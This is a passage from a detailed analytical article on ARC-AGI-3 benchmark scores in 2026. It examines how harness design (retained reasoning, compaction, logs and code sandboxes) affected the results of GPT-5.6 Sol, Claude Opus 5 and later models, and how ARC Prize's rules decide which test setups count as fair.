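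Slow responses also account for some of the gap. Two of the four runs with the Standard harness hit a 12-hour time limit because the model took much longer per reply than with the Provider Adapter harness. In the paper, counting only the first 150 actions of each run reduced the gap between the harnesses from 63 points to 54.

A second experiment in the same paper isolates the harm from truncation. OpenAI's small model GPT-6 Luna saw a fact early in a task and later had to choose it from ten options. With the full history, it was right 200 times out of 200. After truncation had removed the fact, it was right 15 times out of 200, about what guessing would give. When it could look the fact up again, it got all 200 right. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 showed the same pattern, with no correct answers when it couldn't look up the removed fact and 200 when it could.

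As expected, a model can't recall a fact it no longer has. The contrast is useful because an ARC-AGI-3 player often can't look things up. Inviting the model to take notes helped only a little in this task, raising Luna's success from 7.5% to 28.5%. In most cases, the model didn't keep the fact in its notes.

Han and colleagues came closest to repeating OpenAI's experiment on Sol. They first switched to pictures and relaxed the limits, then gave Sol a continuous conversation with OpenAI's compaction. With that last change, its score on the 25 public games rose from 51.7% to 65.8%. They ran Sol through Codex, where OpenAI retains reasoning, so this step probably turned on both settings at once.

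A group outside OpenAI and ARC Prize found that a similar change improved the same model on the same games. The gain was 14 points, compared with OpenAI's 25, but Sol started from a much higher score. In both cases, Sol gained about 29% of the points it had been missing, though the close match is probably a coincidence, since the two setups differ in several ways.

### Seventeen times the score per output token

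Sol's higher score and its sixfold drop in output tokens together give the improvement in score per output token:

$$\frac{38.3}{13.3} \times 6 \approx 17$$

This is a large gain in efficiency, but the score per dollar may not have risen 17-fold, because developers also pay for input tokens. OpenAI didn't publish the total cost.

If output tokens made up half the cost of the official run and the cost of input stayed the same, cutting output to a sixth would lower the total bill by 42%, and the score per dollar would rise about fivefold. If output made up 90% of the cost, the bill would fall by 75% and the score per dollar would rise about elevenfold. The saving would be larger if compaction and caching also reduced the cost of input.

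The drop in output tokens supports OpenAI's explanation of why Sol improved. Sol played better while writing much less, as one would expect of a model that no longer has to work out the game again on every move. If it had improved only because it had more room to think, it would have written more. Tokens per action would be a better test, since a run can also use fewer tokens by taking fewer actions. Han and colleagues give 10,619 actions for the official run, but OpenAI didn't publish a count for its own.

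### ARC Prize's test of GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, ARC Prize ran a larger comparison on OpenAI's newer model, GPT-6 Astra. The model played the withheld semi-private games once with each harness at each of the six levels of reasoning effort. The Provider Adapter harness, like OpenAI's version for Sol, combines retained reasoning with compaction. The last two columns are calculated from ARC Prize's scores and costs.

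| Reasoning effort | Standard: score | Standard: cost | Provider Adapter: score | Provider Adapter: cost | Gain in points | Score per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 | 35.9 | × 2.4 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 | 39.1 | × 3.4 |
| high | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 | 45.1 | × 3.9 |
| medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 | 59.8 | × 6.4 |
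| low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 | 80.5 | × 10.0 |
| none | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 | 61.5 | × 5.8 |

ARC Prize's headline compares the best score in each harness, 62.7% at max effort and 99.9% at high effort, so both the harness and the effort level changed. With effort held constant, the score rose from 62.7% to 98.6% at max effort and from 54.8% to 99.9% at high effort.

ARC Prize ran each combination only once, but the gain appears at every effort level, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. With the Provider Adapter harness, the differences between effort levels are too small to mean much. For example, Astra scored 99.9% at high effort and 98.6% at max, and a second test could easily reverse that order.

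Costs fell at every level too, by 34% to 60%. At max effort, the setting OpenAI used for Sol, Astra's score per dollar rose by a factor of 2.4. That is much less than Sol's factor of 17, although the two models started from different scores and Sol's figure counts only output tokens.

ARC Prize also reports that runs with the Provider Adapter harness were about 3.66 times faster in total across the public and semi-private games at all effort levels, and used 49% fewer tokens. The token figure covers only the 167 combinations of game and effort level that Astra solved in both harnesses, out of a possible 480 (80 games at six effort levels).

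The omitted combinations include every game that Astra solved only with the Provider Adapter harness. The token saving on those games could be larger if Astra got stuck and used many tokens in the failed run, or smaller if that run ended early. The 49% figure combines input and output tokens, so it isn't comparable with Sol's sixfold drop in output tokens.

### What Astra's scores without private reasoning suggest

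With the Standard harness, Astra oddly scored higher with reasoning set to "none" (35.2%) than to "low" (17.5%). This may be because it wrote out its thinking in its visible replies when it had no private reasoning, though this is an inference.

The difference of almost 18 points could also be due to chance, since each score comes from one run. But it would be about three standard deviations if these runs varied as much as the ten runs of Sol in *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*. The costs also fit the first explanation. Astra cost more at "none" ($49,791) than at "low" ($38,166), although it should save tokens at "none" by not reasoning in private. Long visible replies would raise the cost, especially because the harness sends them back with every later request. Longer games would raise it too, and we can't separate the two effects using the published figures. Replays could show whether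 Astra wrote fuller notes at "none".

If Astra produces no private reasoning at "none", the Provider Adapter harness has none to preserve. Astra's score at that level still rose from 35.2% to 96.7% with the harness, so most of that gain would have to come from something else in the harness. The most likely candidate is its use of compaction instead of truncation, which is consistent with the large effect of summaries on Gemini's scores.

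The argument assumes that "none" turns off all private reasoning. The two harnesses also differ in their prompts and in how they format the conversation, which could affect the result. At other effort levels, the model keeps its conclusions in private reasoning, so losing that reasoning may lower the score much more. Sol played at max effort, so the result at "none" doesn't show how much each setting helped it.

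### How far the result applies to Sol

ARC Prize's test is stronger than OpenAI's in several respects. ARC Prize is an outside organisation that ran both sides of the comparison, used games that OpenAI couldn't have studied, and published the scores and costs at each effort level. It also had little reason to favour the new harness, because the results made its original setup look like a serious handicap.

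But the test used a different model, Astra, which is much stronger than Sol and may be better at using what it remembers. Astra scored 62.7% even with the Standard harness. A weaker model could keep all its reasoning and still fail to find a plan. OpenAI's figures suggest that this often happened to Sol, which still missed more than 60% of the available points with both settings on. At max effort, changing the harness removed 96% of Astra's shortfall from a perfect score, compared with 29% of Sol's on the public games.

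Other models show the same pattern. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that the later GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the Standard harness and 100% with the Provider Adapter. Google's Gemini 4 Argon went from 49.8% to 97.5%, so the gain isn't peculiar to OpenAI's models or its API.

ARC Prize's published runs of Gemini 3.8 Flash show where in a game the difference appears. *When the harness decides success* counted how often the model cleared the levels it reached in the 25 public games:

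| Levels | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 39 of 47 (83%) | 47 of 50 (94%) |
| 4 and later | 15 of 26 (58%) | 63 of 75 (84%) |

The model finished nine games with the Provider Adapter harness and none with the Standard one. We would expect a gap late in the game if the Standard harness makes the model forget. But each run has at most one level that the model reached and failed to clear, so the table mostly shows where runs stopped. Later levels are also harder, which could produce a similar pattern without any memory loss.

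All these comparisons support OpenAI's basic claim that preserving more of a model's earlier work can raise its score substantially, but none confirms the 38.3% figure. ARC Prize's list of results up to 20 November 2026 gives no second score for GPT-5.6 with the new harness. The list includes a score of 96.37% for GPT-6.1 Sol, but that is a later model with the same nickname.

An outside group could check much of OpenAI's result without ARC Prize, since the 25 games are public and any developer can turn on both settings. The group could run Sol several times with neither setting, with each setting alone and with both, keeping the prompt and limits the same. This would supply the missing scores for each setting alone and show how much scores vary between runs. Only ARC Prize can run the same test on the semi-private games.

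## Did GPT-5.6 Sol beat Claude Opus 5?

The published results don't show that Sol beat Opus 5. In July 2026 only ARC Prize tested both models on the same games with the same harness, and Opus 5 scored 30.2% to Sol's 7.8%. OpenAI got 38.3% with Sol, but on different games and with a different harness.

### Who made the comparison

OpenAI's post of 29 July doesn't mention Opus 5. OpenAI compares Sol's new score with its earlier one and with the average human tester's. It comes closest to a claim about competitors in the caption to its video, where it notes that no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first level of cd82. It also advises people who compare models to rely on tests that use its recommended settings.

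ARC Prize had announced Opus 5's record five days earlier, so readers were likely to compare the two. The Decoder reported in its headline that OpenAI claims Sol beats Opus 5, and its article puts Sol's 38.3% ahead of Opus 5's 30.2%. The article credits X as well as OpenAI, so someone at OpenAI may have made the claim more directly on X. In the post itself, OpenAI claimed a threefold improvement but did not claim that Sol had beaten Opus 5.

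### Two scores from different tests

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 38.3% | 30.16% |
| Games | 25 public | 55 semi-private |
| Reasoning effort | Max | High |
| Harness | OpenAI's, with retained reasoning and compaction | ARC Prize's official harness |
| Tester | OpenAI | ARC Prize |

Most of these differences probably helped Sol. The harness matters most, since it added 25 points by OpenAI's own figures. Opus 5 had no such help, and The Decoder expected it to score higher in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. François Chollet soon accepted OpenAI's settings as fair, but a score with them still isn't comparable to one without them.

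Opus 5 also played at a lower reasoning effort, because ARC Prize had only a short testing window and tested it on ARC-AGI-3 only at "high". On the older ARC-AGI-2, Opus 5 scored 88.3% at high effort and 90.4% at max, and on ARC-AGI-1 it scored 97.5% at both. GPT-6 Astra later scored about eight points higher on ARC-AGI-3 at max effort than at high with the Standard harness. Opus 5 might have scored a few points more at max effort, but nobody has published such a run.

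The choice of games probably helped Sol too, since the public ones seem to have been easier in July, although ARC Prize's later policy describes them as harder. ARC Prize also commits to publishing each result within 30 days of a model's release or of the end of testing, while OpenAI could decide whether to publish its result after seeing it.

The two models can be compared on only one game, cd82. Sol cleared all six levels with the two settings on, while Opus 5 had cleared at most one, if its runs were already on the leaderboard when OpenAI published its post. But Sol had also cleared at most one level with the official harness, so the difference may be due entirely to the harness. OpenAI also chose which game to show.

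### What Opus 5 might have scored on the public games

A score for Opus 5 on the public games would remove one of the differences. ARC Prize's page on the model doesn't give this score, but The Decoder reports that the full results and replays are public, so anyone could calculate it with the scoring formula.

Opus 5's public score should be at least about 16%, based on the published details. According to The Decoder, Opus 5 finished five public games that no model had finished before, four of them at or above human level. Those four should score about 100% each, and each game contributes up to four percentage points to the overall score.

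To match Sol's 38.3%, Opus 5 would have needed this average on the other 21 games:

$$\frac{25 \times 38.3 - 4 \times 100}{21} \approx 26.5\%$$

A player who finishes the first three levels of a six-level game at human pace scores 28.6%, so Opus 5 would have had to get about halfway through a typical remaining game. The 21 remaining games include the fifth one Opus 5 finished, which would have raised the average a little.

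Estimates of Opus 5's public-game score based on its semi-private score vary too much to show which model would have been ahead. If the ratio between its two scores matched Sol's with the official harness, Opus 5 would have scored about 51% on the public games. Opus 4.8's ratio gives 99%, which is impossible because Opus 5 finished at most six of the 25 games. If the public games were harder than the semi-private ones, as ARC Prize's later policy states, Opus 5 would have scored below 30%. Sol's 38.3% lies between the plausible estimates.

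A more elaborate harness raises Opus 5's score far above all of these estimates. With Strands Agents, a toolkit for building AI agents, the model reached 99.95%. The agent writes its next moves to a file, and a separate program checks them, carries them out and records bad moves in a log the agent can consult. Outside developers can play only the public games, so the score presumably comes from those. Sol reached 96.7% on the same 25 games with the harness in *Schema*. With enough supporting software, both models can play the public games almost perfectly, and the small difference between their scores could easily come from the software.

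### Did the official setup give Claude an advantage?

Part of the July dispute was over whether ARC Prize had treated the two companies' models equally. According to The Decoder, the disagreement was about the older API that ARC Prize may have used for OpenAI's models.

The official harness treated the two models unequally only if it dropped Sol's earlier reasoning and kept Opus 5's. OpenAI found that it dropped Sol's, but no published evidence shows that it kept Opus 5's. Claude's API may have offered a way to keep earlier reasoning, but Opus 5 could benefit only if the harness used it.

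ARC Prize appears to have treated the models alike. It replied to OpenAI that the official scores use a standard approach without provider-specific settings. Its testing policy describes the Standard harness as provider-neutral and lists what staff specify for each new model: its name, reasoning levels and token limits. None of these controls whether a model keeps its reasoning.

The documents don't rule out a difference in the code, though. The harness works with several companies' APIs, which handle reasoning differently, and ARC Prize's guide to the benchmarking tool doesn't explain what happens to each model's reasoning between turns. Because the code is public, a developer could run a Claude model with the July version and check whether the second request includes the thinking from the first response.

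In its post, OpenAI calls the official harness intentionally generic and objects to what such a harness leaves out. It doesn't accuse ARC Prize of favouring Claude.

Later results suggest that the Standard harness lowers Claude models' scores as well. Faisal gives 81.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 with that harness. ARC Prize lists 97.72% for the same model without naming the harness, but the score is so much higher that it almost certainly comes from the Provider Adapter. The 16.5-point difference is 88% of the points that Fable 5.2 missed with the Standard harness. If the Standard harness had already given Claude everything that Anthropic's API offers, the Provider Adapter should have added little.

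This isn't conclusive for Opus 5. Compaction alone could have produced the gain, in which case Claude might have kept its earlier reasoning throughout. The harness may also have changed between July and November.

Claude may have had an advantage of another kind. A harness that keeps only visible replies favours a model that tends to explain itself in them, and under ARC Prize's earlier prompt GPT and Gemini models often didn't. The newer prompt invites notes, but it may not fully change a habit that a model learned in training. The later gains from the Provider Adapter harness fit this explanation:

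| Model | Standard | Provider Adapter | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% | 16.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | 29.7 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | 47.7 |

The OpenAI and Google models gained more than Claude, which would be expected if they left more of their thinking out of their replies. But they could also have gained more because they started lower, since all three models ended up close to the maximum. ARC Prize wouldn't regard an advantage from writing more down as unfair, because it considers deciding what to write down part of the test.

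### Why Opus 5 scored so much higher than earlier models

Opus 4.8, the previous model in the same line, scored about 1.5% on the semi-private games, so Opus 5's score was about 20 times as high. The newer prompt can't explain the increase, because ARC Prize had already introduced it when it tested Opus 4.8. No published change to the harness explains the increase either.

ARC Prize attributed the gain to stronger logical reasoning, which it said let the model explore, plan and act more independently in unfamiliar games. According to The Decoder, Opus 5 translated games into algebraic notation and worked out equations for reflections, which ARC Prize's researchers had not seen a model do before. Such equations would be useful in a game like ar25, where the player must understand mirrored movement. Compact notation may also have helped Opus 5 retain more information. If it wrote the equations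 in its visible replies, the official harness carried them forward, and keeping them short left room for more information.

The Decoder suggested another explanation for the gain, that Anthropic trained Opus 5 on similar puzzles. Anthropic developed the model after ARC-AGI-3's format became public. It could have paid people to label useful actions, mistakes and recoveries in puzzle games of the same type, then used reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it, to encourage exploration and planning. Anthropic hasn't explained the gain, and The Decoder stressed that none of this shows that Anthropic trained Opus 5 on the actual games.

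Practice on the same type of game could explain a score of 30% on the withheld games, but memorizing the public ones couldn't. ARC Prize checks for overfitting, or training too closely to a particular test, by comparing scores on the public and semi-private games. That comparison wouldn't detect general practice, which should raise both scores. OpenAI had almost as much time as Anthropic to give its model such practice, since ARC Prize launched the benchmark 15 weeks before GPT-5.6 came out and 17 weeks before Opus 5 did.

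Guanghan Ning tested the idea with Witness, a private benchmark of interactive puzzle games that Ning built. Opus 5 scored 43.4, a statistical tie with Anthropic's Fable 5 and with Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 by much less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but scored lower than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thought this pattern was consistent with training on data from the genre, but acknowledged that Witness can't show what data Anthropic used.

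Greg Kamradt, president of the ARC Prize Foundation, replied that the results don't rule out a broader improvement in reasoning. The puzzle with common mechanics may not test how a model handles anything new, and the poor result on the unusual game could be isolated. Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games, although it was far behind overall. Opus 5's overall Witness score had risen, so Kamradt thought nobody could tell how broad the gain was without looking more closely at how the model handles other unfamiliar games.

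Ning later accepted that the model had improved more broadly on Witness, though far less than on ARC-AGI-3, and compared this to the history of coding tests. Models first mastered HumanEval, an early set of short programming problems, and later did well in frequently updated competitions and practical work. By that account, ARC-AGI-3 would get the most training effort first because it is the best-known target, and wider ability would follow.

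After that clarification, the two mostly disagree about how broad the gain is. Kamradt is right that one game is weak evidence of a decline. But a comparison with Fable 5, which belongs to a more powerful line of Anthropic models, gives Ning's view some support. Opus 5 and Fable 5 scored about the same on ARC-AGI-2 (90.4% and 89.2%, according to ARC Prize) and tied on Witness. On ARC-AGI-3, however, Opus 5 scored about ten points higher than Anthropic's "Fable-class" models, which ARC Prize put at around 20%. One would expect this pattern if something specific to ARC-AGI-3 had helped Opus 5.

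The same 20% also makes Opus 5's result look less sudden, because its score was 20 times that of Opus 4.8 but only about one and a half times that of the best models Anthropic already had. Witness may also be too coarse to separate strong models. Kimi K3 tied with the other two on Witness but scored only 60.4% on ARC-AGI-2, about 30 points below them. The tie could equally mean that Witness tests a different skill.

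### The ranking in late 2026

Newer models have overtaken both Sol and Opus 5, and which company leads depends on the harness. With the Provider Adapter harness, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scores 100%. With the Standard harness, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 leads with the 81.2% that Faisal reported in December, while GPT-6.2 Astra scores 70.3%.

OpenAI's lead with the Provider Adapter harness is so small that a second run could change the order. Each of the 55 semi-private games is worth about 1.8 points, so the 2.3-point gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 is little more than one game. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon is between them on ARC Prize's list, with 99.09%.

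Anthropic's lead with the Standard harness is clearer. Fable 5.2 scored 10.9 points higher than GPT-6.2 Astra, equivalent to about six games. If these scores varied as much as Sol's did across ten runs in *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, the difference would be about two standard deviations. The semi-private set has more than twice as many games as that experiment, so its averages should vary less.

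With the Standard harness, the record passed from Sol to Opus 5 in July, to GPT-6 Astra in September and to Fable 5.2 by early December. Claude Sonnet 5.5 may have held it in between. ARC Prize lists a 72.44% score for that model on 28 September but doesn't name the harness.

The only Opus 5 score on the list is still the 30.16% from July. OpenAI has published results for Sol on the public games with OpenAI's memory features, but neither Anthropic nor ARC Prize has published a matching test of Opus 5 with Anthropic's.

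## Which setups count as a fair test?

ARC Prize set out its testing rules in *ARC-AGI-3*, months before the dispute with OpenAI. For the official leaderboard, it tests models through a general-purpose API, with no special preparation for the benchmark and no harness designed for the games. Every model gets the same system prompt and no tools. ARC Prize compares this to testing a person who walks into its testing centre without having heard of ARC-AGI-3.

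The rule targets two kinds of overfitting. Task-specific overfitting occurs when developers who know the public games train a model or build a harness for them and then test it on the same games. Domain-specific overfitting occurs when developers prepare a system for this type of game in general, for example by training on many imitations or writing strategies into the harness. In ARC Prize's view, even choosing a model's tools by hand can inflate its score, because a person has done part of the thinking.

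ARC Prize's evidence for the rule is a Duke University harness that raised Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a version of tr87 but left it at 0.0% on bp35. The zero on bp35 may have been due to the model as much as the harness. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a later Duke harness that Claude Fable 5 used to average 97.4% on the 25 public games, counting the better of up to two runs per game. That average means it lost only 65 percentage points across all the games combined, so it must have scored at least 35% on bp35. But anyone could study the public games by then, so this doesn't show that the harness would work as well on games its designers had never seen.

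The rule doesn't restrict what providers do behind their APIs. *ARC-AGI-3* acknowledges that a model could be using its own tools there without ARC Prize knowing. ARC Prize also expects the best general ideas from harnesses to end up behind the API. Its example is chain-of-thought, in which a model reasons step by step. Researchers first applied the technique to GPT-3 from outside, and OpenAI later built it into its model o1.

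### Chollet's ruling of July 2026

François Chollet responded to OpenAI's result by ruling out any harness that is "custom-made to solve the benchmark" or has built-in knowledge of the benchmark's format, according to The Decoder. He considered general-purpose API settings fair if the provider hadn't developed them for ARC-AGI-3 and all API users could turn them on. He acknowledged "a potential parity issue" when companies use different settings, but accepted it "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported".

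Chollet said that ARC Prize had gone back and forth with OpenAI about how best to test its models, especially over compaction, and that he was glad the company was starting to find the answer. By his account, the right setup hadn't been obvious to OpenAI either. The Decoder read this as a concession that ARC Prize's test had put Sol at a disadvantage, but the remarks it quotes are more guarded.

The ruling is largely consistent with the original rule, which already allowed general features behind an API, although the official harness hadn't used them. But OpenAI's July result only partly met Chollet's reporting condition, because the company named the two settings but didn't publish the cost of the run.

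### Retained reasoning and compaction

Retained reasoning passes Chollet's test most easily, because the setting contains no information about the games and any developer can use it. OpenAI was already recommending in 2025 that developers pass reasoning along, but it made keeping reasoning from all earlier turns the default only with GPT-5.6, which came out after ARC-AGI-3. Nothing suggests that OpenAI made the change for the benchmark.

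Compaction passes for the same reasons, provided nobody adapts it to the games. Anthropic lets users write custom summary instructions. If a tester used them to have Claude record what every tile does and how each level differed from the last, the instructions would contain knowledge of the benchmark, even though the feature is general. OpenAI encrypts its compacted output, so an outsider couldn't read it to check for similar tailoring.

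A feature that a provider has tuned for the benchmark is harder to judge. Suppose a company trained its compaction system on thousands of invented grid games and then offered it to all customers. The feature would be general-purpose and open to everyone, so the test's fairness would depend on whether the company had developed the feature for ARC-AGI-3, which only the company would know. An outsider could check whether the feature helps about as much on other long tasks. A much larger gain on ARC-AGI-3 would be suspicious, but it could also occur because the games depend unusually heavily on memory.

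ARC Prize accepts a commercial API for its verified leaderboard only if the API brings in more than $10 million a month, reasoning that a company with that many paying customers is under pressure to build products that work generally. This rule discourages features that help on a benchmark and harm everything else, but it does little to prevent extra training on puzzle games that doesn't make the model worse for customers.

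A model itself can also contain knowledge of a benchmark, which rules about harnesses can't remove. ARC Prize found a sign of this when it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on the older, static puzzles. The prompt gave the colours only as numbers and didn't mention ARC-AGI, yet the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which matches ARC's own colour code. The suspicion that Anthropic trained Opus 5 on similar games raises the same concern.

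### Duke's PRO-LONG and the code sandbox

PRO-LONG turns the model into a coding agent with a complete record of its play. After every action, the harness adds the move, the model's stated plan and the new grid to a log file. The harness never summarizes or drops anything, and the log of a single game can exceed 320,000 lines. The model can search the log or analyse it with a Python program, so the log doesn't have to fit into its context window. The model then writes a list of up to 20 actions to another file, and the harness carries them out.

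Fox and colleagues tested which parts of this matter by giving GPT-5.5 different tools:

| What GPT-5.5 had | Average score, public games |
|---|---|
| The log, and a tool for reading files | 23.1% |
| The log, with text search added | 27.2% |
| The log, with Python added as well | 38.3% |
| The log and all tools, including writing files | 41.2% |
| All tools, but no log | 24.0% |

The model scored about 24% with either the log or the tools alone, and 41% with both. In the game m0r0, where the player moves two blocks through a maze, the model used the log and the tools to write a simulation of the game and search it for routes of more than 50 moves. It scored 100% in all five runs, compared with an average of 34.2% without the log. In cd82, where the grid shows most of what the player needs, the log made little difference.

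The method isn't specific to ARC-AGI-3. Fox and colleagues also tried it on NetHack, a dungeon game in which death ends the run. GPT-5.6 played five games in a row, and its best progress score averaged 24.5% when it kept a log of all of them and 13.5% when it didn't. What fails Chollet's test is the prompt, which contains a good deal of knowledge about the format:

| | Official prompt at launch | PRO-LONG's instructions |
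|---|---|---|
| Aim | Win the game | Solve every level, then keep the number of actions low |
| What a higher score means | Not mentioned | The player has cleared a level |
| Time limits | Not mentioned | Most games reset the level after too many steps |
| Reading the grid | Not mentioned | Find connected shapes and consider which are players, walls, goals or displays |
| Experimenting | Not mentioned | Test new ideas with one or two actions before committing to more |

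The advice to use fewer actions matters because ARC Prize scores models on how few they use. A tester could delete these lines and still have a general coding agent with a log.

Chollet's ruling alone doesn't exclude a general code sandbox, since providers offer code execution to all their API customers. But ARC Prize aims to give humans and AI the same test, and its human testers couldn't run code, so it leaves tools off unless a model's published configuration declares them. Web search is also a general feature, but ARC Prize keeps it off because a search could leak the withheld games.

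The comparison with people supports letting a model keep its reasoning between moves, since people remember their thoughts, but it doesn't support letting the model run Python. This is probably the best reason for treating the two differently, although it doesn't appear in Chollet's quoted remarks or ARC Prize's policy.

ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra in PRO-LONG to see what it would do with a sandbox. In the maze game tu93, Astra wrote a program to find routes, then added programs to handle combat, deal with patrolling guards, and check its predictions against the grid. ARC Prize treats the results as the joint performance of the model and its tools.

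### General agent kits

Strands Agents attributes its 99.95% score with Opus 5 to the same minimal harness that developers use in their products every day. That harness is general, but the code published with the result adds a layer for ARC-AGI-3 that uses PRO-LONG's tools and prompts the model for a list of game actions. This layer disqualifies the setup under Chollet's standard.

The Strands code also appears to start a new agent each time it needs more moves. If so, Opus 5 scored almost 100% without carrying its private reasoning from one call to the next, because it could look everything up in the log. Retaining reasoning is then not the only way to give a model a usable memory.

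Chollet had already responded to a similar claim in March, when the company Symbolica reported 36% on the benchmark's first day. Its harness had a main agent that delegated work to an Explorer, a Theorist, a Tester and a Solver. In the Hacker News discussion *Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3*, a commenter relayed the developers' statement that the harness wasn't specific to ARC. Chollet replied that it was "100% ARC-AGI-3 specific" and told readers to look at the prompts. Someone who had worked on early versions of Symbolica's kit explained that it can connect an agent to any kind of software. Both descriptions can be correct, since a general kit can be used with specific prompts. Chollet judged the harness by its prompts, which is the more useful test because almost any harness contains some general software.

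AVO, a research agent from the chipmaker NVIDIA, is harder to classify. NVIDIA first used it to speed up code for graphics processors, then connected it to ARC-AGI-3, where it scored 100% on the public games with Opus 5. The model got text grids and a list of available actions, but no description of the rules or the goal. NVIDIA didn't build the agent for the benchmark, though it borrowed parts of the interface from VISTA, the MIT harness that was built for it. AVO more clearly fails the availability requirement, because it isn't a setting that any API user can turn on, and Strands Agents points out that NVIDIA hasn't released the code. NVIDIA warns against reading the difference between 100% and ARC Prize's 30% as a measure of what AVO contributed.

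Some harnesses acquire their knowledge without a person writing it down. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists an agent with nine skills that its developers extracted automatically from competition logs. Those skills are knowledge of the benchmark, so Chollet's wording excludes the agent. The leaderboard also lists Continual Harness, which rewrites its own instructions, memory and skills as it plays. In *Continual Harness*, Karten presents ARC-AGI-3 as a test of whether such a system can discover hidden rules without human-written task descriptions. If it starts each game knowing nothing about the format, what it learns during the game is arguably part of its performance. Chollet's two categories don't settle this case, because the harness isn't a provider's API setting and doesn't necessarily contain knowledge about the games.

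A general-purpose harness doesn't guarantee a high score, either. In May 2026 ARC Prize adapted one called OpenClaw to the games, gave it memory and code tools, and got 5.2% on the public set. The models available that spring were much weaker than Opus 5, so the low score is better evidence of how much a harness depends on its model than of OpenClaw's quality.

ARC Prize sees some value in work on harnesses. It publishes such results on its community leaderboard, where developers report most of the scores themselves and submissions need only be general-purpose and reproducible. It also pays for some of this work through its competition, which offered $37,500 at its first milestone for the best open-source entries by the end of June. First place went to an agent that plays by writing and running Python. ARC Prize describes the agent as similar to the Duke harness.

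### Should a test match how people use the model?

OpenAI argues that a test should use a model the way its customers do. Sol keeps its private reasoning in ChatGPT and Codex, so someone who uses the official score to choose a model for long tasks could pick the wrong one.

If a fair test should match real use, OpenAI's test didn't go far enough. Customers who use Sol in Codex can also have it write and run programs, but OpenAI's test gave it no such tools. Sol in Codex with a searchable log would be a better test by this standard, and its score would measure the whole product. That would be useful to a buyer, but it wouldn't answer ARC Prize's question about how well a model copes with a problem nobody has prepared it for. A provider can also decide for itself which of its features count as normal use, after trying them on the public games.

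OpenAI could answer that memory is different from tools, since Sol's training shaped how it uses its own earlier thoughts. This is a good reason to allow the two settings, but it is narrower than the claim that benchmarks should match real use.

ARC Prize wants all models to use the same interface, so that a difference in scores can't come from one company's better software. It thinks a future AGI should be able to work with that interface. It also says that people and models got the same prompt and the same list of available actions, and that neither group was told this was an ARC test.

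The same interface can hinder a model more than a person, because after each move the model loses whatever it kept in private reasoning, while the person still remembers their thoughts. People who knew they would forget their thoughts this way would start taking careful notes. The launch prompt included no warning that models would lose their reasoning, and a model may treat the later prompt's invitation to take notes as optional.

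The argument about a future AGI also applies better to high scores than to low ones. A model that does well in the Standard harness has shown that it can both manage its own notes and solve the games, but a low score may come from a failure at either. ARC Prize can point out that managing notes is becoming less of an obstacle, since Fable 5.2 reached 81.2% in the Standard harness by December. The objection is much stronger for a model like Sol in July.

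### The two harnesses of September 2026

ARC Prize resolved the dispute by keeping its original test and adding another. According to its September report, the Standard harness compares models using the same minimal interface, while the Provider Adapter harness measures how well a model does with the context-management features its provider designed for it. ARC Prize promised to report both results for future models and label them clearly.

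Reporting both scores is better than choosing one, because a large difference between them means that a model depends on its provider's memory features. A small difference means that it can keep what it needs in its own notes. For Astra at max effort, the difference was 36 points. Neither score measures reasoning alone, but having both lets readers see whether memory is the problem.

The Provider Adapter harness gives up some of the parity that Chollet mentioned. One company may offer better summaries than another, and that difference will affect the score. If an open model's developer doesn't offer an API, ARC Prize uses another company's, so any context-management features would come from a company that didn't help train the model. ARC Prize's policy gives retained reasoning and compaction as examples of permitted features, but it doesn't list all of them or explain how the foundation would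 judge a new one.

ARC Prize has only partly kept its promise about labels. In its testing policy, it says only that it "may" report results from both harnesses. Its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* notes that each result comes from one harness or the other, but its separate list of results still didn't name the harness in late November.

The foundation still designs the games, writes the rules and decides which results qualify. As a check, Todd Gureckis of New York University, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute and Vishal Misra of Columbia review its methods and policy, but not individual results. Under the policy, companies should not treat the tests as a development tool or expect repeated rounds of feedback. This rule is harder to maintain when testers have to work out with each company how to use its features, as ARC Prize did with OpenAI over compaction.

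### Reasoning the tester can't read

With the Provider Adapter harness, ARC Prize preserves reasoning that it can't see. Its staff can still watch every move in a replay and read the model's visible replies. But a model that keeps its earlier reasoning has less need to write notes, so the replays may explain less about why it succeeded or failed. If it abandons a good plan, the staff can't tell whether compaction removed the plan or the model rejected it.

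ARC Prize has relied on readable reasoning for some of its most useful findings. For its analysis of 160 replays, it read GPT-5.5's and Opus 4.7's reasoning alongside their moves. Gemini 3's reasoning also provided the evidence that the model had learned ARC's colour code. If a model recognized the benchmark but its reasoning was encrypted, ARC Prize would probably never find out.

The public record can be incomplete even when a provider returns readable text. According to ARC Prize's developer guide, *ARC-AGI-3 Benchmarking Harness*, the software shortens long outputs and reasoning to keep the data it sends with each action within 16 kilobytes. The full responses remain in the tester's local files.

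OpenAI gives some outside testers access to the raw reasoning. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, received it for GPT-5.6 Sol, along with a guide to setting up Codex for outside assessors. In return, METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report before publication. ARC Prize, whose donors include AI companies, would find such terms hard to accept because it promises not to withhold, edit or delay results at a sponsor's request. Setup guides would be easier to adopt, and if every provider published one before testing began, disputes about which settings ARC Prize should have used would be less likely.

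### Withheld games and stored data

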